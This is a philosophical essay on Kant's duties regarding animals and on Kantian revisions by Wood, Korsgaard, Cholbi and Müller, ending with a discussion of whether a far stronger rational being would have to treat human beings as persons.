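Most of the harm people do to animals probably belongs in the middle of the bottom row, because it doesn't change people's moral feelings. Billions of animals suffer and die every year, and Müller attributes this mostly to what the anthropologist Barbara Noske calls the "animal industrial complex" rather than to cruelty. This legal and economic system keeps most participants from seeing the suffering they help to cause.

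Kant's argument applies only once someone notices that an animal is suffering. A woman who buys a pork chop in a supermarket doesn't see the pig suffer, so she has no sympathy to suppress. If she came across an injured pig on her way home, she would be as upset and as willing to help it as she was before she bought the chop. The same may be true of someone whose pension fund owns shares in the slaughterhouse.

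If Peter Carruthers is right that almost any serious motive separates an act from a cruel character, a slaughterhouse worker may keep his sympathy even though he sees the animals suffer. A man who beats a dog to hear it howl gets used to enjoying its pain and may come to enjoy the pain of others, but a man who cuts off piglets' tails because his family needs the wages is not learning to enjoy pain.

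Nearly everyone in the meat industry can say something similar. The farmer has a loan to repay, and the slaughterhouse manager has to match his competitors' prices. An industry can therefore torment millions of animals even if no one working in it wants them to suffer.

This doesn't fully excuse the manager. Kant permits killing animals only without torment, whatever the killer's motive, and stunning pigs with carbon dioxide probably fails that condition. But if Carruthers is right and the manager's sympathy is intact, Kant's rule still prohibits what he does, but the reason for the rule doesn't apply to him. A Kantian would have to keep the rule without that reason or accept exceptions that Kant didn't mention.

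She could also argue that people who spend years causing suffering for a living cannot still respond to it as they did at the start. This is plausible for many of those who handle the animals, but it does not help with the shopper.

### Can Kant condemn industrial farming?

In §17, Kant discusses killing animals, working them and experimenting on them, but not how people should keep animals they mean to eat. A laying hen arguably works. Breeders have produced hens that lay so many eggs that their bones often break, and it is reasonable to call this work beyond their strength. But a pig that stands on a concrete floor for months while it gains weight does no work.

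Kant could condemn the pig farmer only under his general ban on treatment that is both violent and cruel. Keeping an animal in a crate where it cannot turn round is violent at least in the sense that it takes force, and it is cruel if the word covers causing great distress to save money. In Vigilantius's notes, Kant condemns people who let animals suffer distress, which supports applying the ban here. Condemning the farmers who keep pigs this way, and the companies that instruct them to, would be a fair extension of his view, subject to Carruthers's doubt about whether these people's own feelings suffer.

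Kant has a harder time condemning the customers, who pay for all this but never see it. One possible argument is that they wrong the worker. In the Doctrine of Virtue, Kant says that people should not tempt others to do things that their consciences will later reproach them for (6:394). If the worker violates a duty to himself when he torments pigs, a customer who pays for cheap pork helps tempt him to do so. She would then wrong him, even though she owes the pig nothing and her own sympathy is unharmed.

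The argument at least connects the customer with what happens on the farm. But it fails if the worker's motive keeps him from wronging himself. It also gives pigs an odd kind of protection. If a company replaced its workers with machines, so that nobody had to watch the pigs suffer, the customer would no longer be tempting anyone, but the pigs would be no better off.

### Looking away on purpose

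The shopper may have had good reason to suspect how pigs live and may have deliberately avoided finding out. Denis thinks people have an imperfect duty to stay informed about how their actions affect others. Müller also quotes an earlier article in which Svoboda argues that someone who ignores animal suffering she could relieve misses a chance to improve her character.

Müller replies that people need to pay attention to one another's suffering because they may have a duty to relieve it. They have no such duty to animals, so Kant gives them no reason to find out how an animal really feels. They only have to respond well to what they happen to notice. The owner of the panicking cat meets that standard, since he was sincerely pleased by what he took to be joy.

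Attention is partly a habit, so a shopper who gets used to ignoring unpleasant facts about pigs may find it easier to ignore unpleasant facts about the people who sew her clothes. Kant could object to this habit for the same sort of reason that he objects to dulled sympathy. But this objection also depends on her psychology, and some people who pay no attention to how their meat is produced still care how their clothes are made.

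Zanchet's reply does not depend on what happens to the shopper's sympathy. Kant calls lying, including lying to oneself, the greatest violation of a person's duty to himself as a moral being (6:429). Zanchet describes a meat-eater who believes that causing animals unnecessary harm is wrong. She tells herself that the industry is too large to respond to one customer, so her purchases do no additional harm, and she avoids thinking about it further. According to Zanchet, she is hiding from herself that her real reason for eating meat is that she wants to, and so she breaks a perfect duty.

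Research on how people defend eating meat suggests that her behaviour is common. In studies Zanchet cites, most justifications are that meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. People often know enough to doubt these claims but prefer not to test them. The excuse about one customer also makes it tempting to give up. According to Zanchet, Chignell's *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* (2020) draws on Kant's writings on religion to argue that reasonable hope can keep people acting from duty even when their own efforts seem to achieve nothing.

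Whether Zanchet's argument applies depends on what the person knows. Someone who has never had reason to think eating meat might be wrong is not deceiving herself, and Zanchet accepts that the duty doesn't apply to her. Zanchet considers this a minor limitation, because every moral theory has to make allowances for people who can't see that a moral problem exists, and because few people can remain so unaware now that the media report on how farms treat animals. She also accepts that some people knowingly do wrong without making excuses.

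A more serious difficulty is that Zanchet's meat-eater deceives herself only because she already believes that harming animals unnecessarily is wrong. A shopper who had read Kant might sincerely say that pigs suffer on farms, that she owes them nothing, and that buying a chop has no effect on her sympathy. She may be mistaken, but she isn't lying to herself. An excuse can be dishonest only if there is something to excuse, so the duty to be honest with oneself cannot by itself make buying the chop wrong.

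It works better against someone who refuses to watch a film about pig farming because she expects that sympathy for the pigs would make her feel she had to stop buying pork. Kant's advice not to avoid the sight of poverty concerns only human suffering, but his reason for it would apply to her too.

### Interests that nobody weighs

Camenzind thinks the defenders overlook something more basic than these cases, which is that an animal's interests have no moral weight for Kant. Altman writes that human interests "do not automatically trump animal interests", and Camenzind replies that for Kant there is nothing to trump. Kant says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that animals can arouse love or fear in us but never respect, which we feel only for persons (5:76). On his view, the reason not to burn a cat alive is what a person owes to himself.

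This may matter even if the person is not allowed to burn the cat, because an animal's interests can settle questions on which human feelings have no bearing. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two ventilation systems for chicken sheds. They cost the same to buy, but the one that is cheaper to repair will let several thousand more birds die of heat over the years. The engineer will never visit the sheds, and the number of deaths means little to him. Anyone who gave the birds' suffering even slight weight would have a reason to spend a little more on repairs, but it is hard to find such a reason in Kant.

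The number of animals affected also makes little difference to Kant, because a duty to oneself concerns the state of the agent. A company director who signs an order that affects a million hens may dull his sympathy no more than a man who torments one dog every day, and may well dull it less.

Kant bases human dignity on reason, not on the capacity to suffer. Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that if only reason is an end in itself, human beings as well as animals have merely indirect moral status in many areas of life. Kant can answer this objection for human beings because he makes the happiness of others an end that everyone has a duty to adopt (6:385), so a toothache matters morally when it makes a person unhappy. He does not extend this duty to animals, although they too can be in pain.

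Schopenhauer called Kant's view of animals "odious and revolting". The philosopher Christina Hoff argued more calmly in 1983 that an animal's well-being seems good in itself and that attempts to see it otherwise are unconvincing. *Kantian duties towards nature* objects that critics who want a moral theory to fit their intuitions assume those intuitions are sound. This is a fair warning, since people have had strong intuitions in favour of many bad practices. But it does not help Kant much, because he himself trusted ordinary moral opinion.

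### Kant, Singer and Regan

The easiest way to judge the claim that Kant protects animals about as well as his rivals do is to compare him with two of them. Peter Singer, the utilitarian, holds that people must give equal weight to similar interests, no matter whose they are. A pig's interest in avoiding pain therefore counts as much as a human's interest in avoiding the same amount of pain.

Tom Regan bases his view on rights. He calls animals such as pigs and dogs "subjects of a life", meaning that their lives go well or badly for them whether or not the animals are useful to anyone else. Chignell describes Regan's theory as Kantian in a broad sense, because Regan argues from the kind of considerations Kant gave for human dignity to the conclusion that people may not treat animals merely as means.

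Singer and Regan both write less about working animals than about farming and experiments, so the entries on labour mostly follow from their general principles.

| | Kant | Singer | Regan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless killing | Permitted for almost any reason | Depends on what the animal loses, including any wishes it has for its future, and on what others gain | Forbidden, except in rare emergencies |
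| Labour | Permitted within the animal's strength; gratitude after long service | Permitted if the benefits outweigh the burden to the animal | Forbidden if people treat the animal as a mere resource |
| Painful experiments | Permitted for a practical purpose if nothing else would achieve it | Permitted only if the gain outweighs the suffering | Forbidden, whatever the gain |

All three condemn someone who torments a cat for fun, and they can even agree about some deaths. Regan imagines an overloaded lifeboat that holds four people and a dog, and says the people should throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying than any of them would. Altman also discusses lifeboat cases, which give his view some support.

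Kant is occasionally the strictest. A utilitarian has to count the pleasure of twenty thousand people at a bullfight, even if she decides that the harm to the bull outweighs it. Kant gives the crowd's enjoyment no weight in favour of the fight, and if the spectators enjoy the bull's pain, he counts this against them. Basaglia rightly sees this as an advantage.

But for the most common uses of animals, Kant is usually the most permissive. In his view, a farmer who painlessly kills a healthy young pig for its meat does nothing wrong. Regan would say that the farmer violates the pig's rights, and his theory would rule out all animal farming. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer considers whether killing an animal with no sense of its own future might be acceptable if another, equally happy animal takes its place. He would still object to most of the meat people eat, because the animals suffered before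 they died.

Kant, Singer and Regan differ most clearly on experiments. Kant and Singer could both accept Banting and Best's work on insulin, which killed many dogs but saved millions of people, while Regan could not. If as many dogs had suffered for a slightly better hay fever treatment, Singer and Regan would have grounds to object, but Kant would not. European law weighs harm against benefit, so on this point it is closer to Singer than to Kant. Altman's conclusion that Kant's results do not contradict those of his rivals is therefore too generous.

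### Svoboda's reformulation

Svoboda does not try to show that people have no duties *to* animals. He claims only that duties to oneself can protect animals better than Kant's critics suppose, and that a view built on them deserves to be considered alongside views like Singer's and Regan's. He starts from the duty to improve one's own character. A person who has this duty may not do anything that wears away her virtues or gives her vices. Svoboda then adds two principles:

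1. Anyone who knowingly causes an animal or plant unnecessary harm weakens a virtue, develops a vice, or both.
2. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would have achieved the same purpose.

It follows that people have a duty to themselves not to knowingly cause unnecessary harm. Svoboda thinks this would require many people to become vegetarians or vegans, since they could feed themselves properly with less harm to animals. He also derives some positive duties. Someone who abandons a dog after years of service is to blame, but someone who passes up a chance to help preserve a wetland may not be, because she can improve her character in other ways.

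Svoboda rejects the complaint that this makes kindness selfish, arguing that nobody becomes benevolent by thinking only about his own benevolence. He compares it to friendship, where someone who tries to be a good friend but ignores his friend's needs will fail. Likewise, someone who wants to be kind to animals has to care about their well-being.

Svoboda's account closes several gaps in Kant's position. Kant allows a man to kill his pig painlessly just to avoid the trouble of finding it a new home. Svoboda can object because the reason is trivial and the pig loses its life. He applies the idea of harm even to plants, so he cannot mean only suffering. He can also object to the well-informed shopper, who knows how producing her pork harms the pig and could eat something else. He doesn't have to show that her sympathy has weakened.

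The regretful slaughterhouse worker is a harder case. Earning a living isn't trivial, so his guilt depends on whether he could reasonably earn it another way. The slaughterhouse's owner usually has more choice.

Svoboda's principle covers only harm that people cause knowingly. He says that causing harm unknowingly might also weaken a person's character, but he doesn't argue for this, so the principle doesn't apply to a shopper who never suspected that her purchases harmed animals. The principle also doesn't require people to weigh harm against benefit. Relieving hay fever is not a trivial purpose, so if the only way to do it were to make ten thousand dogs suffer, their suffering would count as necessary.

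The first of Svoboda's two principles is also open to question. He imagines a man who tortures kittens for amusement but has trained himself so thoroughly to distinguish them from people that he is no more likely to harm a human being. Svoboda says the man still damages his benevolence. If benevolence means readiness to help people, this is a psychological claim, and it conflicts with the example, because in the example the man is as ready to help people as he ever was. If benevolence includes concern for kittens, the man clearly lacks it, but then Svoboda needs to explain why a good person would care about kittens for their own sake when she owes them nothing.

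## What would other Kantians permit?

Svoboda bases the kitten's protection only on people's duties to themselves. Other Kantians think the kitten itself must matter morally. They keep much of Kant's ethics but change his account of what has worth, or of what it is to have a duty to someone. These changes lead to different verdicts on killing, labour and experiments.

### Wood: respecting the parts of reason

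Allen Wood, an American Kant scholar, makes the smallest change. He agrees with Kant that all our duties come from the worth of rational nature, but denies that we can respect rational nature only in persons. The argument he published in 1998 runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational nature is an end in itself, so we must respect it.
2. Respecting it includes respecting its parts and preconditions, even in beings that don't have the whole.
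3. Many animals have some of these parts. They feel, want things and act to get them.
4. So respect for rational nature requires us to respect animals as well.

The second step would also explain why we must respect a newborn baby, who can't reason yet. But in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, Cholbi (2014) reports that James Skidmore and Emer O'Hagan object to this step because they doubt that respecting rational agency requires respecting its components. Similarly, someone can revere a cathedral without revering a pile of stones in a builder's yard.

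Wood could reply that a dog's desires are not like loose stones, because the dog lives by them. That is true, but then the reason to care about them seems to be that the dog's life can go well or badly, not that wanting things is part of reasoning. Wood's principle also has the odd result that, if a chimpanzee has more of the parts of reason than a sheep, burning the chimpanzee would be worse even if the burn hurt both animals equally.

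It is also unclear what respect for a part of reason requires. Korsgaard (2012) points out in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights* that people value things in different ways. A country might guard and cherish its prince like a jewel but never let him do anything he chose. So saying that an animal has something valuable in it doesn't tell us how to treat it.

Wood's principle clearly counts against tormenting an animal or killing it for fun. Moderate work seems acceptable, since a horse that pulls a cart can still use its capacities. But we can't tell from the principle alone whether a farmer may kill a pig for bacon, or whether a researcher may hurt a dog to find a cure.

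### Korsgaard: what is good for a creature

Korsgaard bases her theory on what people commit themselves to when they make a choice. Suppose a woman with a migraine lies down in a dark room and asks the children next door to be quiet. In *Interacting with Animals* (2011), Korsgaard argues from this kind of choice to duties to animals. Applied to the woman, the argument has four steps:

1. She treats relief from her pain as worth pursuing, and expects other people to take it into account.
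2. The relief is only good *for her*. When she expects others to respect it, she claims that what is good for her matters because she herself matters.
3. The pain is bad for her because she is a creature that can suffer. Her ability to make moral laws has nothing to do with it.
4. She makes her claim as a universal law, so it covers every creature for whom things can be good or bad. Animals are such creatures.

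Korsgaard concludes that people are ends in themselves in two senses. They make laws for one another, and they have a good of their own that others must respect. Animals are ends in themselves only in the second sense.

Müller denies that choosing something means expecting others to care about it. If a collector has good reason to want a rare stamp, anyone else who wants it has the same kind of reason to bid for it, but people who don't collect stamps need not help him get it. Müller also denies that people must think they matter in order to act. His example is Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who wrote to Kant in despair. She thought very little of herself but still pursued her aims.

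Korsgaard has a partial answer. She writes mainly for readers who already accept that human beings have claims on one another, and asks them what those claims are based on. These readers don't need the first step proved, so the remaining question is whether the reason we must consider the woman's pain also applies to a dog's.

The last two steps are therefore the crucial ones, and a traditional Kantian can resist them. He can say that the woman's pain matters because it is the pain of a *person*, and that her law covers only other persons. Korsgaard replies that when the woman decides whether some goal is worth a headache, she can't be respecting her own choice, because she hasn't made one yet, so the headache itself must count against the goal. This shows that pain matters to a person before she chooses anything, but not that it matters in a creature that never makes such choices. Still,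 it would be strange for the woman to say that her pain is bad because of how it feels, but that the same feeling in a dog doesn't matter at all.

### What could an animal agree to?

Kant's rule against using people as mere means requires that they be able to consent. Animals can't consent, and even kind people trick and force them. A rescuer may lure a stray cat into a baited cage, and the cat has no say in whose home it goes to. Korsgaard asks whether it is plausible that animals *would* consent if they could, rather than concluding that we should leave them alone. She says this requires an arrangement that benefits both sides, is fair, and lets the animal live something reasonably like its own sort of life.

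The explanation is more useful than the question because we can find out whether a horse has company and room to move. A horse that could consider an offer of work would be a very different animal, and nobody knows what it would say. A miller who ties his horse in a narrow stall every night and never lets it meet another horse breaks no condition in Kant's clause on work, but he fails Korsgaard's test because the horse doesn't live anything like a horse's life.

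Korsgaard thinks people may keep animals as companions and use them as guards, in search and rescue, and to help the police and people with disabilities, provided the animals have proper living conditions. She says that keeping animals for wool, milk and eggs "might possibly" be permissible. Her caution is justified because, as Müller notes, most egg and dairy farming involves killing surplus or unprofitable animals, and the animals would be very unlikely to agree to that.

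Korsgaard rules out killing animals early for food or for their pelts, however well they have lived and however painlessly they die. The man in Kant's story could perhaps have come to fair terms with the sheep for its fleece, but not for its pelt. She leaves open whether a starving person may kill an animal to survive. If that is permissible, she says, it isn't simply because killing the animal does the most good.

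Korsgaard argues that morality in Kant's sense is about how we treat others, not about making the world as good as possible. This is her answer to some people's worry that if animals are ends in themselves, we will have to protect every rabbit from foxes. We can stop hunting even though we can't stop foxes from doing so.

### Korsgaard on laboratories

Korsgaard also thinks no animal would agree to torture for the sake of scientific knowledge. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, she concludes that all painful, invasive or fatal medical experiments on animals are wrong. Those experiments would include Banting and Best's work on insulin.

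Korsgaard rejects harm-benefit weighing because she thinks pain is bad only *for* someone. A dog's pain is bad for the dog and a child's illness is bad for the child, but no third creature has both, so there may be nobody for whom the total is better or worse. She calls this a difficult and controversial question. Most people think that a doctor with one dose of painkiller should give it to the patient in the most pain, and Korsgaard can accept this as long as the doctor harms nobody by doing so. But a serious drawback of her view is that she cannot say that a cure for thousands of children justifies causing one dog slight pain.

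She adds that even if weighing makes sense, nobody has the figures. Each discovery depends on earlier ones, and people have been cutting up animals to learn from them since Roman times. We would have to decide whether to count all those animals, including those from which researchers learned nothing. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to have weighed the harm done to animals for a particular cure, but less serious for a committee judging one new experiment.

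Korsgaard's argument about saving lives is weaker. She says that animal research as a practice only extends lives, and doubts that this justifies tormenting animals. But every doctor who saves a patient only extends his life, and the extra years can matter a great deal. The first diabetic to receive insulin would otherwise have died at fourteen, and he lived to be 27. If the experiments on dogs that led to insulin were wrong, they were wrong because of the harm to the dogs.

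### Cholbi: animal welfare as a final good

Korsgaard calls it inconsistent to rule out all trade-offs for human beings while allowing them for animals' interests. Cholbi defends almost exactly this combination.

He thinks Kant went wrong in dividing all goods into two kinds. A good will is good unconditionally, while everything else is good only on the condition that it goes together with a good will. Courage, for example, makes a murderer worse, and Kant thinks no impartial observer could enjoy seeing a wicked person prosper. Cholbi argues that animal welfare fits neither category:

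1. When a cheetah lives well, this is good for the cheetah, whatever anyone's will is like. Its welfare is therefore not a conditional good, and it isn't a good will either.
2. Human happiness is already a *final* good for Kant, meaning that we want it for itself and not as a means to something else. Kant makes it conditional because the pursuit of happiness can corrupt people.
3. Animal welfare resembles human happiness, but it can't corrupt a cheetah, which has no morals to lose.
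4. Animal welfare is therefore a final good without Kant's condition, and we should treat it as an end in itself.

He concludes from this that people have an imperfect duty to promote animal welfare. They must take this aim seriously, but they need not rescue every animal they could.

The last step is the weakest, as Cholbi admits. He says he has no positive argument that this good creates a duty, beyond the claim that moral agents should respond appropriately to what is good. Kant would ask why reason requires us to respond to it. Cholbi considers this demand a dogma that Kantians can give up without losing much, but his opponents think it is the main point of Kant's ethics.

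Cholbi uses Kant's distinction between dignity and price to explain why trade-offs are acceptable for animals but not for people. Kant says that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, unlike something with dignity (4:434). In Cholbi's view, persons have dignity and animal welfare has a price. He therefore thinks a hiker may shoot a bear if that is the only way to save a child. Wardens may also cull some animals to benefit others, or capture a few members of an endangered species for study. Nobody may do such things to people without their consent. Korsgaard's charge of inconsistency doesn't quite succeed, because Cholbi gives a reason for treating animals and people differently, though he takes it from Kant without defending it.

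His verdicts are close to Kant's. He doesn't require vegetarianism, but he condemns keeping farm animals in misery, preventing them from living as their species does, and killing them painfully. He rejects painful experiments when a painless method is available, whether the aim is knowledge or human happiness, which removes the doubt about Kant's two conditions. He doesn't discuss labour separately, but his principles would allow it if the owner gives enough weight to the animal's welfare.

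Cholbi would have trouble rejecting Singer's idea that an equally happy animal could replace one that dies. Singer applied it to his family's dog Max, and Korsgaard objects that another dog's good experiences wouldn't be good for Max. Cholbi says that animal welfare has worth, "not animals as such", so he has little to say against a farmer who painlessly kills a happy young pig and raises an equally happy one instead.

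Cholbi also can't say how much suffering a human benefit justifies. If ten thousand dogs had to suffer for a slightly better hay fever treatment, he would, unlike Kant, at least count their suffering. But he thinks human needs and animal welfare have no common measure, and he doesn't claim to resolve such conflicts. He considers this a merit of his view because these conflicts are hard. Many are, but the hay fever case doesn't seem to be.

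### Duties to animals, or still only regarding them?

Korsgaard accepts that we have no duties to animals in Kant's sense, since we can only owe such duties to a being whose will can constrain ours. Animals don't make laws with us, so we "make claims on ourselves on their behalf". She grants that Kant was right *to that extent* to trace our duties concerning animals to duties we owe ourselves.

But Korsgaard thinks we can owe something to someone in another sense. A country's citizens make its law against murder, and foreign visitors don't. But the law protects visitors too, so someone who murders a visitor wrongs him as well as the citizens. Korsgaard thinks people wrong animals in the same way when they break a moral law that protects animals.

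Müller objects that Korsgaard has changed what it means to owe a duty "to" someone. She says that our duties to other people are directed at them because they can constrain us under a shared law. Animals can't do this, so it is unclear what directs any duty at them. The duties she describes are therefore still only duties regarding animals. The example of the foreign visitor doesn't help her much, because he is a person, like Kant's passive citizens.

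Müller is right on Kant's definition. But Korsgaard's duties protect animals far more than Kant's do, because hers don't depend on anyone's sympathy. A shopper who never sees a pig suffer has as much reason not to pay for its death as someone who works in the slaughterhouse. Korsgaard has trouble explaining why the pig, and not only the moral community, has a complaint when the shopper buys the pork anyway.

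### Müller: the happiness of others

Müller tries to avoid this problem by giving up the idea that a duty to someone requires constraint by that being's will. On his view, an agent's own reason does all the binding. He starts from Kant's argument in the *Doctrine of Virtue* about the aims people have a duty to adopt:

1. Reason must set some end of its own. Otherwise it could only tell people how to get what they already want, and nothing would be an unconditional duty.
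2. Human beings ultimately aim at either happiness or moral perfection, their own or someone else's.
3. Nobody can have a duty to seek his own happiness, because he wants it anyway. Nor can he have a duty to make others morally perfect, because only they can do that.
4. This leaves his own moral perfection and the happiness of others.

Müller sees no good reason to exclude animals from these "others". He uses "happiness" broadly, to cover how an animal feels, and he borrows Cholbi's point that animals never deserve to be unhappy. He admits that the argument doesn't strictly prove that we must promote anyone's happiness. It only leaves the happiness of others as a candidate, so anyone who wants to exclude part of it has to say why.

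Müller then argues against using animals. Suppose a farmer feeds his pig well, scratches its back and calls the vet when it is ill, but plans to slaughter it in the autumn. The farmer cares about the pig's happiness only as long as this is compatible with his plans. Müller calls this a self-interested limit on benevolence and considers it a vice, like taking pleasure in other people's misfortunes. Even the back-scratching lacks moral worth when it is part of such an arrangement.

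The argument covers farming, labour, entertainment and research, but not every benefit people get from animals. A gardener may put a passing horse's droppings on his roses. A sanctuary may charge visitors to see its animals if this is the best way to pay for their care.

As it stands, Müller's argument would also condemn ordinary trade. A baker who sells bread to hungry people instead of giving it away also lets his own interests limit his benevolence, and Kant didn't think this wicked. Müller allows people to use animals for bare sustenance, because people may have an indirect duty to keep themselves alive. But most trade is for more than sustenance, so he needs to explain why letting self-interest limit benevolence is a vice in the farmer but not in the baker. The obvious explanation is that the farmer kills the pig, but then the wrong lies in what he does to it and not only in his attitude.

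Medical researchers may have a better defence, because they can say that they act for the happiness of others. Müller replies that they should then act like people facing a real moral conflict, which means feeling some regret, looking for another method and trying to avoid the same conflict in future. They also may not choose the animals as victims on the grounds that human beings deserve happiness more. Banting and Best might pass this test if they could give some other reason for putting the children first, but a laboratory that routinely orders dogs every month would fail it.

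### Eating an animal that is already dead

Müller also argues against eating animals, without relying on the harm that meat production does. He thinks arguments from harm have two weaknesses. First, shops order meat in bulk, so one customer's decision may not save any animal. Second, if lightning kills a cow, eating it does no further harm, yet many vegetarians would still object to treating it as just another food.

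Müller instead appeals to a duty to oneself. People recently had duties to the cow, so he thinks they owe it to themselves to treat its death as important and its body as more than an everyday resource. He compares this with Kant's view of lying, in which a liar becomes contemptible in his own eyes partly because he has also wronged someone else.

This explains why some vegetarians feel as they do, but it may not forbid what they want forbidden. Müller quotes the philosopher Bob Fischer's observation that it is only a contingent fact that people show respect for the dead by not eating them. The same point applies to Müller's own argument, which seems to condemn someone who thoughtlessly eats a sausage at a petrol station. A family that ate a cow with some ceremony and remembered the living animal would be harder to condemn.

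### Are these theories still Kantian?

Müller reports that some Kant scholars, including Georg Geismann, complain that some writers borrow Kant's vocabulary for their own purposes but abandon the substance of his theory. The complaint also has some force against the four theories here. Kant's argument that people have duties only to human beings depends on his account of obligation, and none of the four theories can give animals more than he did without loosening or bypassing that account.

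This shows that the theories aren't Kant's, as their proponents would agree. Cholbi calls his own view a "somewhat radical departure" from orthodoxy. To show that the theories are worse than Kant's, a traditional Kantian would have to say what is lost. The most likely answer is Kant's explanation that duties bind us because we impose them on ourselves through reason. Korsgaard and Müller keep this explanation. Cholbi gives it up for animals, because he thinks we simply find that their welfare is good, so the objection is strongest against him.

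Müller can add that Kant never mentions constraint by other people's wills in his own argument for promoting their happiness. But Müller's view makes broken promises harder to explain. If a man breaks a promise to a friend, he seems to owe her an apology because she had a claim on him. Müller has to explain this without appealing, as Kant can, to her authority over him.

The table compares all five views. The entries for Wood, and those on labour for Cholbi and Müller, follow from their general principles.

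| | Killing | Labour | Painful experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Permitted if quick and without torment | Permitted within the animal's strength; gratitude after long service | Permitted for a practical purpose if nothing else would achieve it |
| Wood | Forbidden for fun; unclear for food | Permitted if moderate | Forbidden without a serious purpose; otherwise unclear |
| Korsgaard | Forbidden for food or pelts | Permitted if fair, good for both sides and compatible with the animal's own sort of life | Forbidden, whatever the gain |
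| Cholbi | Permitted for food if painless and the animal lived well | Permitted if the animal's welfare gets enough weight | Forbidden if a painless method exists; otherwise no general answer |
| Müller | Forbidden for one's own benefit, except perhaps to survive | Forbidden if the owner's interests limit his care for the animal | Forbidden as a routine; perhaps excusable in a real conflict of duties |

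## Would human beings count as persons for a far stronger rational being?

Kant and the four Kantians who revise him disagree about animals, but they all forbid using a person merely as a means. They have in mind how human beings treat one another. Kant also thought that an agent as far above humanity in power and intelligence as we are above animals would have to regard human beings as persons, if it could reason about morality. He says so a few lines after the scene in which man takes the sheep's pelt.

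### Equals "of whatever rank"

Kant writes that once man sees that he may not treat other people like sheep, he has entered into an equality with all rational beings, "of whatever rank they may be" (8:114). The German text, reprinted in a bilingual edition of *Mutmaßlicher Anfang der Menschengeschichte* (1993), describes this equality as man's claim to be an end himself, to be valued as one by everyone else, and to be used by nobody merely as a means.

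Kant then says that "higher beings" might surpass man in natural gifts beyond all comparison, but that this would not give any of them a right to deal with man merely as it pleases (*nach bloßem Belieben zu schalten und zu walten*). Twelve years later, in the *Anthropology*, he used almost the same German words to say that people can do as they like with animals (7:127).

Kant's sentence about higher beings seems to leave two loopholes. He says that superior gifts give no right over man, but some other fact might. He also rules out only treatment "at mere pleasure", so a higher being might still rule man for good reasons. Man's claim not to be used merely as a means mostly closes these loopholes, because he holds it against every rational being, whatever its reasons. The claim still allows some authority, since Kant thinks a government can have authority over people without using them merely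 as means.

Kant calls his playful essay "Conjectural Beginning" a pleasure trip, but he makes the same claim in his most serious books. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that nobody may use a human being merely as a means, "not even God" (5:131). In the Doctrine of Virtue he says that a person can measure himself against every other rational being in the world and value himself as its equal (6:435). He adds that humility before the moral law is proper, but that nobody has a duty to be humble in comparison with another finite being, even a seraph.

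Kant had thought about higher beings since his youth. In his *Universal Natural History* (1755), he supposed that most planets have inhabitants or will have them one day. He thought an uninhabited planet matters less in creation as a whole than a desert island does on earth (reprinted in Freunde Kants, *Kant Zitate*, 2024). He guessed that the inhabitants of the outer planets were cleverer than we are, and borrowed a joke from the poet Alexander Pope about beings who would marvel at Newton as we marvel at an ape. In 1786, Kant would have considered Newton the equal of such beings, if they existed.

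### Potatoes, livestock and soldiers

In §55 of the Doctrine of Right (6:344–346), Kant asks what right a state has to spend its subjects' property and lives in war. He first sets out an argument that he suspects monarchs have dimly in mind:

1. People own what they have made, and may use it up.
2. Potatoes and farm animals are plentiful only because people grow and raise them, so people may consume and destroy them.
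3. A country's inhabitants are numerous only because the state protects them. Without it, as an English version of the passage in *The Science of Right* puts it, enemies and wild beasts would threaten every household, and so many people could not find enough to live on.
4. The subjects are therefore mostly the sovereign's own product, and he may lead them to war as if he were taking them hunting.

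Kant accepts this argument for animals but rejects it for human beings, especially citizens. He says that citizens have "a share in the legislation" and must be regarded "not merely as means for others but as Ends in themselves", in the translation excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizems must give their free consent via their representatives*. The state may send them into danger only if they have agreed, through their representatives, both to war in general and to each declaration of war.

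A stronger agent could use the monarch's argument almost word for word if it had cured our diseases and doubled our harvests, so that billions of people owed it their lives. Kant would answer that increasing the number of persons does not give anyone ownership of them. He says the same about parents, who may not destroy their child as if it were something they had made, because a free being cannot be a product of that kind (6:280–281).

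Kant's answer to the monarch requires citizens' consent, given through their representatives, but if those representatives approve a war, the state may still send citizens to die in it. A stronger agent could likewise ask human beings to do dangerous work, as long as it didn't force or deceive them into agreeing.

It is also unclear how far the answer applies outside a state. Citizens share in legislation because they live under a common government, and human beings might share no government with a stronger agent. Kant would reply that they ought to form one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he held that every rational being has an innate right to freedom and a duty to enter a civil condition that makes this freedom real.

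Korsgaard explains why Kant thought good intentions were not enough. Even if the strong always left the weak alone, the weak would keep their possessions and act on their own judgment only because the strong allowed it (6:312). Kant thinks this dependence itself violates their freedom. So even a kind stronger being would owe human beings laws that bound it as well as them. But somebody would have to enforce those laws, and the people who most needed them would be the least able to do so.

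### Why more intelligence doesn't mean more standing

Kant can call a human being and a seraph equals because he thinks moral standing depends on having a capacity, not on how much of it one has. The political philosopher John Rawls later explained this kind of equality by comparing it to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside even though some lie nearer the centre. In the same way, two people are both persons even if one reasons much better than the other.

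The kind of reason that matters here is the ability to give oneself moral laws. In "Conjectural Beginning", Kant says that reason as a mere instrument for satisfying inclinations does not make us equal to higher beings. If equality depended on that instrument, a higher being would have a better one, and it would be natural to rank it above us. Similarly, he says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that reason would not raise human beings above animals in worth if it did for us only what instinct does for them (5:61).

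Korsgaard describes this ability by distinguishing rationality from intelligence. An intelligent animal learns from experience. A puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive learns to avoid both, but it can't ask whether it has good reason to avoid them, which takes rationality. The British philosopher Mary Midgley wondered how intelligent an animal would have to be to gain moral standing on Kant's account. Korsgaard thinks this question confuses intelligence with rationality.

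Her distinction supports counting human beings as persons even beside a far stronger agent. Such an agent might learn in a second what takes us a century, and foresee the results of its actions a thousand years ahead, but these are gains in intelligence. When a woman who has borrowed money asks herself whether she may break her promise to repay it, she does what Kant thinks makes someone a person. She asks the same question the stronger agent would ask, though it would probably answer faster and act on the right answer more often.

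If an agent can be highly intelligent without being rational, a stronger agent might outwit every human being without ever asking whether it had good reason to pursue its ends. Kant's claim to equality holds only among rational beings, so on his account such an agent would have no duties and, like a tiger, would not wrong us if it harmed us.

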